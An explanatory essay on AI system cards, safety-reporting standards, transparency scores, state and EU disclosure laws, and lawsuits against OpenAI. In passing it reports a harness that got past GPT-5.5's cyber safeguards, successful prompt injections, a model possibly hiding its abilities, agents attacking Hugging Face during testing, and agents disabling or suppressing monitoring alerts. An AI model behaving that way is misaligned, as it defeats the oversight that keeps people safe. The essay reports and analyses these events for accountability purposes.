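*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for these reports, but it covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each where it gives only the minimum. On safeguards, for example, a report earns half a point if it states which ones were on and whether testers tried to get past them, and the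 full point if it also describes how hard they tried. A high score does not mean that the model is safe, since a company can describe a bad test thoroughly.

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 for outside testers applies to more kinds of test, including tests of agents. OpenAI wants every report to state what the test is meant to show: what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. Together, the two documents suggest that a system card should give the following for each important test:

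1. the exact version tested, and how it differs from the one on sale
2. which safeguards were on, and how many requests the model refused
3. the effort at elicitation, including the prompts, tools, harness, number of attempts, time and cost
4. the number of questions and runs, and how the testers scored the answers and checked the scoring
5. the uncertainty of the result, and how skilled people did on the same test
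6. the threshold, whether the developer set it before seeing the results, and how the result compares with it
7. what outside testers found, and any serious disagreement about what the results mean
8. what the developer withheld or did not test, and why

Elicitation matters in tests of safeguards too. When the UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent to build a harness that applied the same bypass throughout a conversation. The harness got forbidden content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A card that reported only tests with simple prompts could have made the same safeguards look much stronger.

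Developers can easily leave what they did not test out of their published results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a model card with a space for listing these gaps, such as safety in other languages. The card's claims apply to one release only, and anyone who retrains the model has to test it again.

McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to report any notable disagreements and how long they had to interpret the results before release. If OpenAI had done this for its April 2025 GPT-4o update, users would have learned at once that some experienced testers thought the model felt slightly off.

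### A claim rewritten so that it can be checked

Suppose a system card contains the line "the model refused 99% of harmful requests". This line and all the figures in the longer version below are invented.

| Rewritten claim | Why the addition matters |
|---|---|
| "We tested the version that we are releasing today, with its safety training and filters on and account bans off." | An earlier version might behave differently. The reader also learns that the product has one more protection than the test. |
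| "We sent it 2,000 requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. Twelve specialists wrote them, and we did not use them in training." | "Harmful" could otherwise mean mild insults, and a model may refuse requests it has seen in training more reliably than new ones. |
| "It responded safely to 1,980 (99.0%, with a 95% interval from 98.5% to 99.4%)." | With 99 safe responses out of 100, the interval would run from about 94.6% to almost 100%. |
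| "An automated grader scored the responses. Two specialists rechecked 200 and disagreed with it on 4." | The grader's 2% error rate is larger than the 1% failure rate, so the result is less certain than the interval suggests. |
| "It also refused 42 of 1,000 harmless biology questions." | A model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful requests. |
| "Six experienced testers then spent 40 hours each trying to get harmful answers to 50 of the requests. They succeeded with 9 (18%)." | One attempt at each request does not show what a determined attacker could achieve. |
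| "In June, before these tests, we had set a limit of 10%. We are therefore offering detailed biology answers only to verified laboratories." | The reader can see that the product failed, and what the company did about it. |
| "A government institute attacked the same version with 50 requests of its own and succeeded with 11." | The institute has less reason than the company to want a good result. |
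| "We have left out the requests and the successful attacks because others could copy them. The institute has read them and confirms that our description is accurate." | The reader knows what is missing, why, and who has checked it. |

The company could truthfully have published the original line even though its product had failed the company's own limit. The longer version is under 200 words, and a company that had tested properly would already have all the figures.

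### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. The company called it its most capable model yet, so the 2023 commitments almost certainly covered it, as *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report on 27 June.

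Google explained that it had treated the first release as a preview and that it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). It also told Fortune that it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worried that one report per family would leave out versions retrained for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

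The preview label is a poor excuse, because commitment 6 concerns public releases and the public was already using the model. If such a label can postpone the report, the company decides when its own duty begins. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AISI, had tested Gemini 2.5. That suggests the model was tested but Google did not publish the results when it should have. But Transformer had argued during the delay that without a model card, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had failed to test the model or only failed to publish the results.

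OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, also in 2025, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" and that other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4, so this defence works only if the frontier in the 2023 scope clause moves with each new release. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research agent weeks before publishing its system card.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said in the meantime that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which also call for public reporting.

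### What the published reports contain

A report published on time can still be hard to check. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM criteria. For most tests, two analysts worked separately before all three authors settled their disagreements, and the companies could object before the scores became final. The three authors had helped write the criteria, which did not exist when the companies published their reports.

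OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question or a full account of the elicitation. OpenAI's card for o3 stated that the model did not reach the High threshold in any category, but none of the three reports specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

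These omissions could mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier form of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder form in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

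In December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They gathered the information themselves for six companies and used reports submitted by the companies for the rest. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36.

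The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop does not measure how much more secretive companies became. The researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

The total score is also a weak guide to safety reporting, because only ten of the indicators directly concern risks and safeguards, while others cover matters such as water use and the company's organisation chart. The more specific findings are more useful. Companies usually disclosed that they had tested for risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

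A larger study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps. It compiled about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, developers and other sources, and checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers none.

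Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test. Where different organisations' scores could be compared, just over half of the pairs showed a gap above the study's 5% limit. Most of these results concern general ability, not danger, and the database may omit some settings that were in the original reports. The study is therefore better evidence about AI testing in general than about the safety sections of system cards.

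### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card for Astra, from September 2026, does much better than the 2025 reports on several items on the list. It states how much computing was used in the search for jailbreaks and explains what that figure leaves out. It includes outside results that weaken OpenAI's own, such as Gray Swan's successful prompt injections and Apollo's doubts about tests the model recognised. OpenAI also admits that it probably could not detect it if Astra deliberately hid its abilities.

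Raw counts let readers work out how uncertain a result is. In the simulation of past coding work, Astra had 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, which give 95% intervals of roughly 24 to 48 and 57 to 92. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance if the tasks are independent. Readers cannot do the same calculation for the figure of 99.8% safe responses to severe biology requests without the number of requests. One failure in 500 and 100 failures in 50,000 both give 99.8%, but the first is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.1% and the second with a rate of up to about 0.24%.

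The card is weakest on the threshold, because OpenAI itself chose the standards for adequate safeguards and for a serious jailbreak.

A card also becomes outdated, so a developer should add later findings to it, such as the UK AISI's report of Astra's unrequested attacks, and date each addition as it would a correction.

### What has to stay secret

Some results would be dangerous to publish in full. A working jailbreak helps attackers until the developer blocks it, and a detailed account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model could help someone do the same. Test questions also have to stay private so that later models do not learn the answers in training.

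But a developer can keep these details secret and still publish the number and type of questions, the scores, and one sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. One of Anthropic's private tests had 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning an attack. Reed and colleagues argue that a single sample would have made the test much easier to interpret.

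McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show any details that must stay out of the report to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. The statement's value depends on the body's expertise and independence. It should also specify what the body saw, because "We reviewed the full results and found the summary accurate" is much more informative than "we were consulted".

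A summary can also mislead if readers cannot see where details are missing. GovAI notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on private information from four developers, left out some context without marking each omission. GovAI acknowledges that longer reports take more work and may make companies less willing to cooperate, but wants clear commitments about what assessors will disclose. A developer could at least mark each gap and give the reason. Readers need to know whether a detail was withheld because it would help attackers or because it would help competitors, since only the first reason has much to do with safety.

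A confidential report to a regulator can contain nearly everything, including the attacks and questions used in testing. Unlike the public, the regulator can also demand more evidence. However, independent researchers cannot check a confidential report for mistakes, and the public has to trust that the regulator has enough skilled staff to read it properly. The best arrangement is probably a full report for the regulator and a public version that marks what has been removed.

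### The laws that now require reports

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned part of the voluntary promise into law. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules, reproduces the legislature's finding that voluntary reporting was not always "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York followed with the RAISE Act. In Europe, the AI Act imposes legal duties, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

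| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Mainly the same large developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
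| What is due by release | A transparency report; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | A similar report | A model report with the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who reads it | The public | The public | The European AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

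Both state laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework. These developers must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) examines this requirement. The 2023 commitments required no report on models used internally. The state laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

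SB 53 allows a company to redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. This makes voluntary thresholds enforceable, but because precise thresholds are easier to break, it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

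The European model report is the most demanding of the three. Under the Code, the company must give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. None of the 2025 reports included samples of this kind. However, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days after release if it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version.

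By December 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European fines are also much larger. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it, so bad publicity may deter such a company more.

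OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 doesn't apply under these laws, because whether a model is covered depends mainly on how much computing was used to train it, not on whether a rival is better. But outsiders often cannot check that amount. Wan and colleagues found that training computing was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, so the public may not know that a report is missing.

The laws also leave part of the promise voluntary. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. New York's law has a similar focus, and the European model report covers systemic risks. Commitment 6 also covers fairness and bias, so a company that published nothing about how its model treats different groups would break the promise but probably not violate either state law.

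## Checking whether the promise was kept

The 2023 commitments use phrases such as "significant attention" that are too vague to mark as kept or broken. To judge a company against them, an outsider has to break each commitment into yes-or-no questions and decide what evidence counts as a yes. Deciding on the evidence is harder because, apart from the reports due under commitment 6, the companies never promised to show the public what they had done.

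### Turning eight commitments into 30 questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories in this way. They took 30 indicators from the wording of the eight commitments, including three for red-teaming and seven for public reporting. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and nothing otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

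Wang and colleagues chose to score each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. The White House had changed the scope clause in September 2023, when the second group of companies signed. The new wording covers models more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced, whatever its rivals have released. This is easier to apply than the July wording, although a company could still leave out a new model that is weaker than its best.

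Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so this is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions. The researchers blame the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents.

### One company, one commitment

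OpenAI's score for public reporting shows how the method works. Its flagship model at the end of 2024 was o1.

| Did the company report… | Point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the model's capabilities? | 1 | OpenAI described them when it released o1 |
| its limitations? | 0 | The system card discusses several safety problems but gives no full account of the model's limitations |
| appropriate uses? | 0 | OpenAI's usage policies list only what is forbidden |
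| inappropriate uses? | 1 | The same policies list them |
| safety evaluations? | 1 | The system card includes them |
| risks to society? | 1 | The system card covers weapons risks and effects on different occupations |
| adversarial tests of fitness for release? | 1 | The system card gives results from outside red-teamers |

OpenAI therefore earned five of seven points, or 71%. A stricter scorer might have withheld the point for risks to society, because Commitment 6 gives fairness and bias as its examples of such risks and the reason given for OpenAI's point mentions neither. Meta lost the same point because its model card did not cover them.

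### The scores

The totals below come from the version of the paper published in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. Because that version is abridged, the figures for the two separate commitments come from the researchers' detailed scoring and may differ from the published averages by a point or two.

| | Total | Red-teaming | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 100% | 71% |
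| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 76.7% | 67% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 33% | 71% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 67% | 71% |
| Apple | 13.3% | 0% | 14% |
| Average of all sixteen | A little over half | 35% | 64% |

The published paper gives the overall average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The average of the company scores it lists is 52.5%. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the conference's website gives 52%. These differences are too small to matter.

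The paper also gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The company scores show that 17% is correct. Eleven companies earned no points, three earned two of the three possible points, and the remaining two must have earned one each, for a total of 8 out of 48.

A company's total score is a poor guide to how well it tests its models. Microsoft has one of the highest totals but earned only one of three points for red-teaming. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they make neither. Others scored nothing for protecting model weights although they hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit each company's role, state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and require regular public reports.

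### Why disclosure is not conduct

A zero in this scoring can mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. A company can reasonably keep the details of how it secures model weights secret, since they could help a thief. The ambiguity of a zero score mostly disappears for commitment 6, because the company promised to publish, so a missing report breaks the promise whatever the company did in private.

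A point is also weak evidence of good testing. OpenAI earned its point for external red-teaming by setting up a network of outside experts to help assess its models, while Scale AI earned the same point by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. Because each item was scored yes or no, the scorers could not give more credit for months of expert work than for one event.

The scoring also excluded evidence that a company would rather not publish. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. The scoring covered o1, not GPT-4o, but a similar story about o1 would not have lowered OpenAI's score.

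Two assessors can also reach opposite conclusions about the same programme. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models, contrary to the commitments. A few months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points for such rewards. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, or the assessors may have read its rules differently.

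The most serious gap is that none of the 30 indicators covers whether a company finished its tests before release, or whether the product was safe. An assessor could check the timing by asking when the company finished testing the version it released, when the public could first use it, and when the report appeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail on the report date, because its first system card came out about three weeks after the public got the model. A scorer who looked only at the end of the year would find a report and award the point.

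### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies from A to F. Seven outside experts assigned the grades using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index does not measure compliance with the 2023 commitments, and only its top four companies had signed them. Each of those four also earned at least two-thirds of the points under Wang and colleagues' scoring. But a company can do most of what a vague promise mentions and still fall well short of what these experts consider safe.

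The experts could judge quality as well as disclosure. Their indicators cover how hard a company tries to bring out dangerous abilities in testing, whether it runs trials with people, and whether outsiders test its models before release. But readers can't check the grades as they can check the seven points for OpenAI, because each expert chose how to weight the evidence and the institute published only the averages. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, which may have influenced its choice of indicators and experts.

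OpenAI came first in risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its tests. Less than six weeks after the deadline for evidence, its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The experts had praised OpenAI for how much it tested, which didn't show that it tested safely. They did advise the company to assess the risks of using models internally before it uses them widely.

### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

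Academic scorers and expert panels cannot force a company to hand over documents, but a state attorney general can demand them by subpoena, usually under consumer protection law. A company that tells customers it monitors its tests is making a statement in the course of business, even though no law may have required the monitoring. The state can sue over such a voluntary statement if it is likely to mislead people.

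California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls several of the company's assurances misleading. OpenAI had said, according to the complaint, that:

- it put appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products
- it monitored its models robustly
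- it tested them in sandboxes strong enough to keep them from doing damage outside
- it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight

California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. No court had ruled on these allegations when International Business Times UK covered the filing in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

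The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. International Business Times UK cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the total does not show how many did any harm. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered its subpoenas mostly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. Even so, the investigation produced a figure that someone searching system cards would probably not have found.

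The state's other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so if it succeeds, a developer that makes no promises about its testing could still be liable for testing dangerously. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls.

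California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them if the court counted each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders could matter much more than a $400,000 penalty.

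OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. Anthropic's breaches support the first point, but the claim about misleading statements depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true, regardless of failures at other labs.

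In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California now cites this report, so OpenAI's openness could also be used against it. If courts mainly punish failures that companies disclose, companies will disclose less. A court could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason to lower the penalty.

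### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 offers a more direct route, because a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published safety framework, whether or not it misled anyone. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in this way with GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026).

The dispute is about whether the framework requires certain safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it requires them only for models that can also work alone for long periods.

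Before SB 53, this would have been an argument about whether a company had kept its word, but now a court could have to decide what one passage of the framework means. A watchdog can allege a breach but cannot impose a fine. The critics seem to have the better reading of the passage, though OpenAI can argue that it read the document as a whole and in good faith.

There is no known ruling on the allegation. California's lawsuit of November 2026 may not produce one, because the state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. If a court did find one violation, the fine could not exceed $1 million. OpenAI could avoid the same dispute over later models by writing its condition into the list of safeguards, which would make the framework clearer but weaker.

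### What product liability asks of testing

People who say a chatbot harmed them can sue without relying on any promise. In a product liability case, an American court generally asks whether the product's design was unreasonably dangerous, whether a safer design was feasible, and whether the maker warned users of dangers it knew or should have known about. The developer's tests then become evidence. The injured person's lawyers will want to know whether the company tested for the fault, what it found, and who decided to release the product anyway.

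In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, treating ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The state alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. On 14 October, eight more attorneys general sued in their own states' courts. They claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

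Forty-one lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, show OpenAI's main defence. On 10 February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people there, six of them at a school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the user's account for conversations about armed violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs, who include victims' families and the provincial government, say two employees had found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

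On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked a federal court in California to dismiss the suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They argue that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as speech, that they had no duty to alert the police, and that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a fixed, tangible product. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due on 17 December to hear OpenAI's separate request to have the case tried in British Columbia.

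The third argument matters most for testing before release. If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs may be able to win by showing that its design was defective, but if it is a service, they will generally have to show that OpenAI was careless, which is harder. OpenAI promised in 2023 to make its "products" safe, but that does not settle whether ChatGPT is legally a product, because the word has a narrower meaning in liability law than in a public pledge.

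The dispute in this case is also about what people did after the system apparently detected the danger, which a test of the model alone would miss. A developer could test this step before release by giving its reviewers realistic invented cases and checking whether they contact the police when they should. It would have to include harmless cases too, because a company that reported every violent story or angry message would send the police to many innocent people.

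Liability encourages testing because a company that never looked for an obvious danger may have to explain why. It can also discourage a company from keeping honest records. Before the release of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, some testers said that the model felt slightly off. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a written record of such a remark against the company. If managers respond by asking staff to write less down, they will have worse evidence for the next release decision.

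### The audit laws

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, so some legislators want independent auditors to check developers regularly. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, more than four years after the first companies made their promise to the White House.

Two California proposals concern who would do the checking. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. An early version would also have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. This defence would have been a strong incentive to get certified, but an injured person could have lost a case because an auditor had missed something. AB 1405, also proposed in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but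 it does not show whether an auditor saw enough to reach a sound conclusion.

An annual audit is a poor substitute for a check before each release. A developer may release and replace several models between audits, and by the time an auditor finds that a test was inadequate, millions of people may have used the product. Annual audits are better suited to matters that change more slowly, such as whether the company follows its framework, keeps its test records and acts on its staff's warnings.

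The result also depends on the standard the auditor uses. If the standard is the company's own framework, a developer with a lax framework can pass easily while a stricter rival fails. The law would also need to specify how much the auditor may see, because at the lowest assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' scale, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company chooses to share.
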